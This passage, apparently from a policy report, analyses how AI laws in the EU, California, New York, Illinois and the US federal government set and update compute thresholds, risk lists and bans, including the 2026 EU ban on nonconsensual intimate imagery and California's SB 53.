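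An outdated entry on the list does less damage because providers can exempt their own systems. A provider that concludes its system poses no significant risk despite its listed use can avoid the high-risk duties by documenting its reasons and registering the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. But no comparable procedure applies the high-risk duties to a dangerous system whose use isn't listed.

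The Commission does not seem to have used its power to amend Annex III. When it consulted national governments in May and June 2025, many said they saw no need for changes, and seven confirmed this in writing. They thought changes would be too early because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

That answer was reasonable in 2025, but it may stay the same for some time, because the European Parliament and Council have since postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reviews due before then will have no enforcement experience to use. Officials have other evidence, including a public consultation and databases of AI incidents, where a serious pattern of harm could appear first. If reviewers wait for experience with the duties instead, the yearly review will achieve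 little until 2028.

The postponement also makes it unclear when the Commission can start amending the list. Article 7 is in the part of the Act that now applies to Annex III systems only from December 2027, yet the Commission's power to amend the list, like its power over the threshold, has been running since August 2024. If the later date governs, the Commission can't use the power until about 20 months before it first comes up for renewal. The wait would have little effect, since a newly listed use would carry no duties before then.

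The first yearly review was late on a natural reading of Article 112, which would make it due by August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. The Commission sent its findings to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026, when the governments' answers were about a year old.

### Banned practices and the 2026 addition

Article 5 originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. These bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

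The European Commission reviews the banned practices every year, but it can only propose legislation to fill any gap it finds. The Act sets no criteria for this review, so officials derived two from its purpose. To justify a new ban, a practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that the existing bans don't cover, and other EU legislation must not already address it sufficiently. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. Applying the second criterion, the Commission concluded that other laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and marked the suggestion for further monitoring.

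Governments showed little sign in 2025 of wanting any new ban. At a meeting on 13 May, most of those present saw no need to amend Article 5, and nine later confirmed this in writing. The European Parliament and Council still amended it 14 months later.

Their preamble cites the "deployment and widespread use" of systems that make such material, and the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images. It names no specific incident. The best-known incident occurred around the start of 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce sexualised images of real women and children.

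The Commission had proposed a regulation to simplify the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Its proposal did not contain the ban, which Parliament and the Council added during the negotiations. The rest of the process was quick:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves the text |
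| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the regulation |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

The ban took just under seven months to enter into force and eleven months to reach its date of application, counting from the start of January 2026, when the problem had become a public scandal. Counted from the Commission's proposal, it took just over eight months and about twelve and a half. Nudification apps had existed for years before either date, so the time from the first harm to the ban is much longer.

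Even so, this is fast for EU legislation. When the ban entered into force, 18 months had passed since France requested a new compute threshold, and none had been set. The ban came first even though its procedure had more steps, probably because more people with the power to act wanted it.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing. The ban applies to users only when they use a system in order to make such material.

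For providers, the ban covers any system intended to make this material. It also covers a general image generator if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it without significant technical modification. The preamble suggests filtering the training data, training the model to refuse requests and checking its output. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the production of such material or make it sufficiently less likely.

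That standard will change as technology improves, without another amendment. A filter that satisfies the law in December 2026 may not satisfy it two years later, once users have learned to get around the filter and better ones exist. This leaves providers with less certainty, because they have to judge for themselves when their safeguards have fallen behind. The description of the banned material won't change in this way. The ban excludes, for example, realistic images of a partly undressed person that reveal no intimate parts and depict no sexual activity. If abusers switched to such images, only new legislation could extend the ban to cover them.

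### Systemic risks in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice already mentioned intimate images and child sexual abuse material in July 2025, a year before the ban became law. It includes them among examples of risks that companies should consider, but not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives those four as:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
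- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of the four systemic risks, a company must define measurable levels of risk based on what its model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use a different kind of test if levels aren't suitable. The categories in developers' own safety policies don't always match these four.

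To find risks beyond the four, a signatory lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on general research, such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews, and on what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also use any relevant information that the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel or a body endorsed by the office has published or sent to it.

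The company then decides whether each possible risk meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk, including the condition that it be specific to frontier capabilities. If a risk does, the company works out scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It must not release the model unless it finds the risk acceptable.

This process can miss serious harms such as nudification. Small, widely available image generators can produce nudified images, so a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to frontier capabilities and drop it from the list. That would be a defensible reading of the code. The open-ended search is better suited to new dangers that appear first in the most capable models, such as a model finding ways to avoid human oversight. A ban or an entry in Annex III is likely to work better for widespread harms from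 ordinary models.

The search also depends heavily on the company's judgement. Identifying another systemic risk creates more work for the company and perhaps a reason to delay its model, so it has an incentive not to find one. The AI Office can counter this by sending information that the company must consider. Signatories must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if a serious incident or a new capability may have made them inadequate. The office gets access to any update within five business days. A company can therefore respond to a new risk within weeks, much faster than legislators could, but it also decides whether a response is necessary.

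The drafters of the code's safety chapter, in the same statement that called for a new compute threshold, asked the Commission to set up a way to review the chapter. They suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. Each review would involve independent experts and others affected by the code, but need not be as thorough as the original nine-month drafting process. They also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, to be used only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments.

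A two-year interval would put the first review in July 2027. That seems slow given how fast models have improved, but each revision could require companies to redo assessments they had just finished. The emergency procedure would make the interval more acceptable, but someone would have to notice the emergency, and the drafters doubted that the AI Office was equipped to do so. They had found that its staff faced constant urgent deadlines and that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". They proposed a separate foresight unit with strong technical expertise.

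Article 56, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, requires the Commission and the European AI Board to "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether codes of practice achieve their objectives. The Commission must also publish its assessment of whether the codes are adequate. The European Parliament and Council set no interval and created no emergency procedure, but they removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. Revising a code should therefore take one fewer formal step, although the Commission has no deadline for starting a revision.

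### Adding a ban while postponing other duties

The Digital Omnibus could both tighten and delay the Act because it was ordinary legislation. Once the Commission had proposed amendments, Parliament and the Council could also negotiate over provisions the Commission had not proposed to change. The preamble presents the ban as part of the same simplification effort because it clarifies what providers must do and so helps put the Act into practice. That connection is rather thin, but it was enough to include the ban in the same text.

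The two changes also required different amounts of preparation. The high-risk duties rely on technical standards that tell providers how to comply, and on national authorities and testing bodies that check whether they do. The European Commission justified its proposal by pointing to delays in all of these, which it said could significantly raise costs. A provider doesn't need a technical standard to know that it can't sell a nudification app, though it may need more guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard in a general image generator.

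The ban still needs authorities to enforce it, and governments were late in appointing some of them. The Omnibus partly avoids this problem for the largest companies by making the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms, and for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office would oversee a chatbot on a major social network, for example, while a national authority would usually remain responsible for a small company's nudification app.

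Timing also helped the ban. The high-risk duties for Annex III would have begun on 2 August 2026, so anyone who wanted to postpone them needed the regulation in force by then. It entered into force six days before that date. A separate proposal for a ban would have had no such deadline and might well have taken longer. It is not clear from the regulation whether supporters of the ban accepted the delay in exchange for it, and no exchange was necessary because there were enough reasons for each change on its own.

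The delay allows more AI systems to reach the market before the high-risk duties begin, and those systems may stay outside the rules for years. The duties for Annex III start 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start a year later than planned, in August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027, before the Annex III duties begin, can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

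The regulation that added the new ban also changed other parts of the Act. It weakened the duty on companies to train their staff in using AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime into rules for that industry. Supporters of the ban had to accept these changes to get it through this regulation.

Critics disagree about whether reopening the Act went too far or not far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Mondaq points out that the regulation did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models. This case therefore gives only limited support to the fear that reopening a law will unravel it. The risk was real for duties that had not yet begun, where few companies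 were already complying and many people wanted to move the approaching deadline.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to use delegated powers by 2 August 2027 to specify which high-risk duties can be limited for products where other EU law gives equivalent protection. The Commission's power to amend Annex III has no comparable deadline.

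## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most capable AI models. California's was the first. Its training-compute threshold is 10^26 operations, a figure that first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order and is ten times the EU's. Legislators twice considered letting an agency change the threshold, as the EU lets the Commission do, but kept that power for themselves. The state's Department of Technology only recommends changes.

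A committee of the state Assembly analysed the bills for its hearings, and its analyses show when the power moved:

| Bill and date of analysis | Who the bill covered | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | A new state division, by regulation, but only the compute thresholds |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Developers with at least one model above 10^26 operations | The Attorney General, by regulation |
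| SB 53, September 2025 (later enacted) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The legislature, after a recommendation from the Department of Technology |

### SB 1047 and its two thresholds

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers assess their models for catastrophic risks before releasing them and keep the ability to shut them down. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered the bill on 18 June 2024, it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

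The committee proposed the clause on updating. A new Frontier Model Division would reset both compute thresholds by regulation every year from 1 January 2027. The committee thought the thresholds might need to fall because later models might be dangerous at about a tenth of the main threshold, the amount of compute used by the best models of the time. It thought they might also need to rise if models above the main threshold proved harmless.

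The fine-tuning threshold worried the committee more. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for its model until someone else had fine-tuned it using nearly a third of the original compute threshold. But OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked details suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning, and it wanted the division to correct the threshold as evidence came in.

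The division could change the compute threshold, but only new legislation could change the $100 million cost threshold. Because a model had to meet both, the division could have raised the compute threshold, but lowering it would have had little effect. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so lowering the threshold to that level would have added few or no models, since almost all of them would have failed the cost test. The committee noted that legislators might have to revise the cost threshold if 10^26 operations became cheaper and models trained with that much compute proved dangerous.

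Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Accounts differ on whether the bill still included the power to update by then. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the final draft adjusted only for inflation. But in September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the vetoed bill as creating a board that would update its scope by regulation. The committee's account is probably more reliable because the committee had worked on the bill.

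In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He did not object to updating the rules. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that his main complaint was that the bill targeted every large model, whatever its risk.

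### Expert advice on designing a threshold

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. They accepted that a law needs thresholds and that officials would have to update them. For the time being, they preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees. They also proposed judging a threshold by how early a developer can know that the law will apply, how easily someone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. Jackson reports that in the final version they said regulators should consider factors besides size, including evaluations of a model's risk and its "downstream footprint".

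Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo had replied to the draft in April. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, which gave their own views, not the institute's. They agreed with most of the draft but thought it gave updating too little weight. They wrote that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" because any fixed threshold will go out of date. They predicted that California's legislators would leave updating out of future bills unless someone championed it.

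Arnold and Bernardo took three objections to updating seriously and suggested an answer to each:

- Companies can't plan if the rules change without warning. Regular reviews with a set procedure and timetable would help.
- An agency might extend the law to systems that legislators never meant to regulate. A purpose clause could prevent this, for example by limiting future changes to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk.
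- State agencies may not know enough to choose a good number. Legislators could pick a competent body and give it money, data and access to experts.

Like Heim and Koessler, they wanted regulators to pair compute with tests of capability. They added four tests to the draft's three: how well the measure follows risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is to the companies concerned, and how easily it adapts. They thought compute does well on evasion and clarity, and less well on adapting.

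### How SB 53 lost the Attorney General's power

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower and mostly required developers to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks. The version of 8 July 2025 applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.) From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation every year. If the Attorney General issued no regulation, the original definition would stay in force.

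Wiener said that he was following the expert group's advice. The draft also contained the kind of limit that Arnold and Bernardo had recommended. The Attorney General's definition, set through rulemaking, had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, seemed able to create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this promptly to the legislature with a proposal. Adding them to the definition required a new law.

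At its 16 July hearing, the committee added a second condition, annual revenue of $100 million, so that the bill would not overburden smaller startups.

By 5 September, legislators had replaced the Attorney General's power with a yearly report to the legislature, in which the Department of Technology would make recommendations. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

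The committee did not explain why anyone opposed the Attorney General's power in particular. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the whole bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. The amendments had been in print for less than a week, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The change therefore looks like part of a general narrowing of the bill, and legislators may never have debated rulemaking on its merits.

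Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. His announcement listed the yearly recommendations under the heading "Responsiveness" (Governor of California, 2025). Arnold and Bernardo's prediction was half right, since the law requires regular reviews but gives the reviewer no power to act on them.

### What the enacted law covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives the three definitions that decide its scope:

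- A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.
- A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
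- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state their summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

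The law also lists dangers in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may escape the control of its developer or user.

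Legislators did less to keep this list up to date than they did for the compute threshold. The department's yearly review covers the three definitions of models and developers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 1047's list ended with a general entry for other grave harms of comparable severity, but SB 53's list has no such entry. It is also narrower than it was in July 2025, when it covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the enacted wording, a model that helped human hackers cause a billion dollars of damage would seem to fall outside the list, because people would be directing the attack.

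### The Department of Technology's first review

The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and repeat them every year. It has to say whether the three definitions still reflect technological developments, the scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets out what it must take into account:

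- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how far a developer can tell, before training or releasing a model, whether the law will apply to it;
- how complicated it is to decide whether the law applies;
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

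If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The department's other criteria are almost the same as those the Attorney General would have used under the July 2025 version of the bill, but legislators removed the Attorney General's power to update the definitions.

The last three items closely follow the expert group's tests. They favour definitions based on compute and revenue, which companies can know in advance, over definitions based on capabilities, which have to be tested. None of the five items directly covers how well a definition tracks danger, although the general instruction to consider recent evidence allows it to be considered.

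The department also has a target for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a reason to raise the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Few of those 200 would still be at the frontier. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but the department does not have to report on dangers from developers behind the frontier. The July draft would have required the Attorney General to do so.

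The department asked for public comments through an online form, which had a question on each of the three definitions and space for other remarks. It reviewed only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. It planned information sessions on how to take part, and it may publish all the responses with respondents' names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page, in the state's register of agency reports, showed no filing by early August. The first report does not seem to have appeared by late November, though it was not yet overdue.

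Even if the department reports promptly, the law will change slowly. Legislators could introduce a bill early in 2027. If it followed SB 53's calendar, the governor would sign it in late September and it would take effect in January 2028, unless legislators made it apply sooner. That would be 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs will grow 9- to 13-fold over those 19 months.

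California can get expert advice faster when its governor asks for it. In September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November and recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing and power for state officials to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. None of the main proposals listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would change SB 53's three definitions.

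These recommendations aren't binding either, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The department's report is due at almost the same time, so legislators may have a suitable bill for acting on it. In a year without other AI legislation, changing one number would require its own bill and a willing sponsor.

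### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day California's first recommendations are due. New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act defines frontier models by compute.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's law with New York's bill as they stood that autumn, when the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. New York's bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, while California's heavier duties depend on revenue. The bill also prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The forum notes that California's law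 provides for yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, and describes no equivalent in New York's bill. Hochul could negotiate substantial changes with the legislature before signing, possibly bringing the bill closer to SB 53. The terms that apply from January may therefore differ from those of the 2025 bill.

A spending test and a revenue test select different companies. New York's original test would cover a startup that raises $2 billion and spends half of it on training before selling anything. In California, the startup would be a frontier developer if its model used more than 10^26 operations, but it would not face the heavier duties until its revenue reached the threshold. An established company with high revenue and an efficient training method could face California's heavier duties but fall outside New York's original test. As chips improve, $100 million also buys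 more training, so a developer can build steadily larger models without reaching the spending limit.

Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. If one state revises its definition, the change does not carry over to the others, so the same model may be regulated as a frontier model in one state but not in another. Under Section 22757.14, California's department has to align with a federal definition where it can, but the section doesn't mention the laws of other states. New York and Illinois officials could still send comments, since the department has to consider input from government bodies.

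### Models that the 10^26 threshold misses

One way to stay below the threshold is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that officials may have to count the teacher's compute too. Otherwise, a company could train a large model, distil it into a small one and release only the small one, which the law wouldn't cover. He accepts that such a rule would be hard to apply, because developers don't always disclose how much compute they used.

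Many companies fine-tune open models that others have published, such as Alibaba's Qwen. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run as well as in later changes. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough base model for customer service. But if the original run didn't count, companies that build AI products on powerful open models would escape the law. Curl would count all the compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI business.

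SB 53's definition may already exclude Airbnb. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations on the model, which suggests that only the company's own computing counts. On that reading, the companies building products on open models are also outside the law. The Department of Technology can only recommend an update to the definition, although Curl writes that it can make one. His solutions would therefore need a bill, unless the Attorney General or a court could adopt them by interpreting the existing law.

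If ordinary efficiency gains continue, they will matter more than either of these cases. Even at Barnett's lowest rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 came into force in January 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by January 2028, the likely date of a first amendment. A model with that capability would be just above the EU's threshold and far below California's.

SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, so it can exempt companies from the heavier duties but can't extend the law to others. For example, a firm with $50 billion in sales has no duties under SB 53 for a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

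The revenue test does keep the heavier duties from spreading to small companies as computing gets cheaper. On Heim and Koessler's figures, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $70 million in 2024 to under $18 million in 2028, and many more small companies could afford it. They would still have to publish reports on their models and report incidents, but they would be exempt from the other duties. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

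The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028. Revenue is also a weak indicator of danger, since having few customers does not make a developer's model safer.

A less noticed amendment probably did more to exempt efficient models. In the July 2025 version, a single model above 10^26 operations made a company a large developer, and its duties then applied to all its foundation models. The company could leave a model out of its safety protocol only if it explained why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. These rules would have covered a distilled model of any size from a leading laboratory. In September, legislators excluded every model below the threshold. This spared companies paperwork on minor models, but the law then relied on the threshold to identify each dangerous model,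 and training compute is poorly suited to that.

### Recommendations or rulemaking

The argument for having legislators set the definition is that it determines who has legal duties, and voters can remove legislators. The Attorney General was also an awkward choice to write the rules, because the same office brings the lawsuits under SB 53 and would have decided which companies it could sue. The office had no obvious expertise in AI, although the same is true of the Department of Technology.

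But the July draft had already removed much of the risk of overreach. The Attorney General could not have extended the law to small developers or to companies far behind the frontier, and the companies it covered would mainly have had to publish documents and report incidents. An error in either direction would have had fairly minor consequences, and the next yearly regulation could have corrected it.

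Rulemaking might not have been quick. The European Commission has still not used its power to change the EU's threshold, and California's Attorney General might have been just as cautious, leaving the original definition in force, as it is now. But under the July draft, one office could have changed the definition, whereas now the department has to recommend a change, a legislator has to sponsor it, both houses have to pass it and the governor has to sign it.

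Legislators can change a threshold quickly. Between early July and early September 2025, SB 53 went from no revenue threshold to one of $100 million, then $500 million. The committee cited the burden on startups and opponents' concerns, but no finding about which developers were dangerous. A recommendation from the department would go through the same kind of bargaining, and section 22757.14 does not require legislators to vote on it or respond. Still, the recommendation would give them public, dated advice to accept or reject. The European Commission has never had to provide such advice about its threshold.

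The limited rulemaking of July 2025 looks like the better design for a law that mainly requires disclosure. The choice is less clear if California adopts the proposals of November 2026, because the definitions might then determine which models the state can order a company to shut down. Companies would have much stronger grounds for wanting elected legislators to set the definitions, but an outdated definition could leave officials unable to stop a dangerous model. Legislators could reduce both problems by setting upper and lower limits for the compute threshold and letting an agency adjust it within those limits each year.

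## The United States' federal thresholds of 2023 to 2025

The threshold of 10^26 operations that California adopted began in an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, where it applied only until the Secretary of Commerce chose a replacement. His administration used it again in January 2025, in a rule on exporting AI models. Neither measure needed a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and less than four months later his Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the export rule.

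### Reporting duties under the 2023 order

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing serious risks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

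The order paired this definition with numbers. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits per second.

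A cluster at the reporting threshold could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in about 12 days at full speed or 29 days at 40% utilisation. It would need around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Requiring owners to report such clusters could show the government who was able to train a very large model quickly, even if they had announced no plans to. A cluster half that size could perform the same number of operations in about two months at 40% utilisation, but its owner would have to report only the model.

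Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Section 4.2 didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence.

The Secretary had to define the technical conditions and then update them "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set no interval or criteria for updates, and Congress had no objection period like the one the European Parliament and Council have. The interim thresholds stayed in place if the Secretary did nothing, so companies always had a number to work with, but the department was under little pressure to replace it.

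The Secretary could change the technical conditions for reporting, but only the president could amend the definition of a dual-use foundation model and its examples of dangerous tasks, which were in a separate section. The examples followed the words "such as", so a new danger could still fit the definition without an amendment. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes the Secretary's power too broadly, as a power to update the definition.

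Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. These models had a separate interim test, which a model met only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster at the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer could have avoided meeting the test by training the same model more slowly on a smaller cluster.

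### The lower threshold for biological models

Section 4.2 gives no reason for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower. The likely reason is that the general threshold would not have covered the specialised models that worried officials. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences learns a much narrower subject than a chatbot, so it needs far less computation to become useful to a biologist or to someone trying to design a pathogen. A general text model trained with 10^23 operations would have used less than 1% of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and the order did not require a report on it.

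The order prioritized biological weapons elsewhere too. Biden commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies that had to cover models trained on biological data. Companies with models above the thresholds also had to report any tests of whether those models made biological weapons easier to obtain, and this requirement applied even before the government issued guidance on testing.

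Cost no longer keeps small developers below the lower threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000. A hundred A100 chips at full speed could perform them in just over five weeks. Many academic laboratories could afford that much computing, so officials would have had to deal with developers who had no lawyers or compliance staff.

The word "primarily" in the biological threshold could also let a developer remove the duty to report a model by training it further. Section 4.2 doesn't specify what the word means, but suppose it means more than half of the training data. A developer who spends 3 × 10^23 operations training a model on biological sequences has to report it. If the developer then spends another 4 × 10^23 operations training the same model on a larger amount of ordinary text, biological data becomes a minority and the threshold rises to 10^26.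 The developer no longer has to report the model, even though its training has used more compute and just as much biological data.

Training compute is a reasonable basis for comparing models only if they learn from similar data for similar purposes. Cyberattacks and the evasion of human control had no thresholds of their own, so a specialised model trained mainly on software code to find security flaws would have had to reach 10^26 operations to be covered. Adding a threshold for each danger would help, but drafters would have to predict which kinds of specialised model will matter, and the resulting list of thresholds could go out of date just as a list of risks can.

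### Commerce's survey and proposed rule

Commerce had 90 days to start collecting information. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The interim thresholds therefore had some practical effect, though the companies' answers were confidential.

On 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). The proposed rule would require companies to notify BIS every quarter of any covered activity planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and noted that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

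BIS kept 10^26 for models and 10^20 for clusters but changed some of the conditions around them:

- The networking speed for a cluster rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude clusters with slower connections.
- The machines no longer had to be in a single data centre, so a company could not escape by linking several sites with fast enough connections.
- Biological models would go into a separate survey, and the proposed regulation had no threshold for them.
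- A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, in line with industry practice.

The proposal's compute threshold for models also seemed weaker than the order's. It applied to any "training run" above 10^26 operations, whereas the order applied to any model trained with more than that amount. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for a later stage, the total would exceed 10^26, but neither run would exceed it alone. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, so it might have treated the two stages as one run, but the text was unclear on this.

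BIS asked for comments on the thresholds by 11 October and expected to keep updating them. It suggested that updates might limit how many more companies were covered as the technology spread, which implies it was thinking mainly of raising the thresholds. It offered no method for deciding when to raise them and did not discuss lowering them as training became more efficient.

Commerce does not seem to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, just over four months after BIS published the proposal. The interim thresholds had gone unchanged for nearly 15 months.

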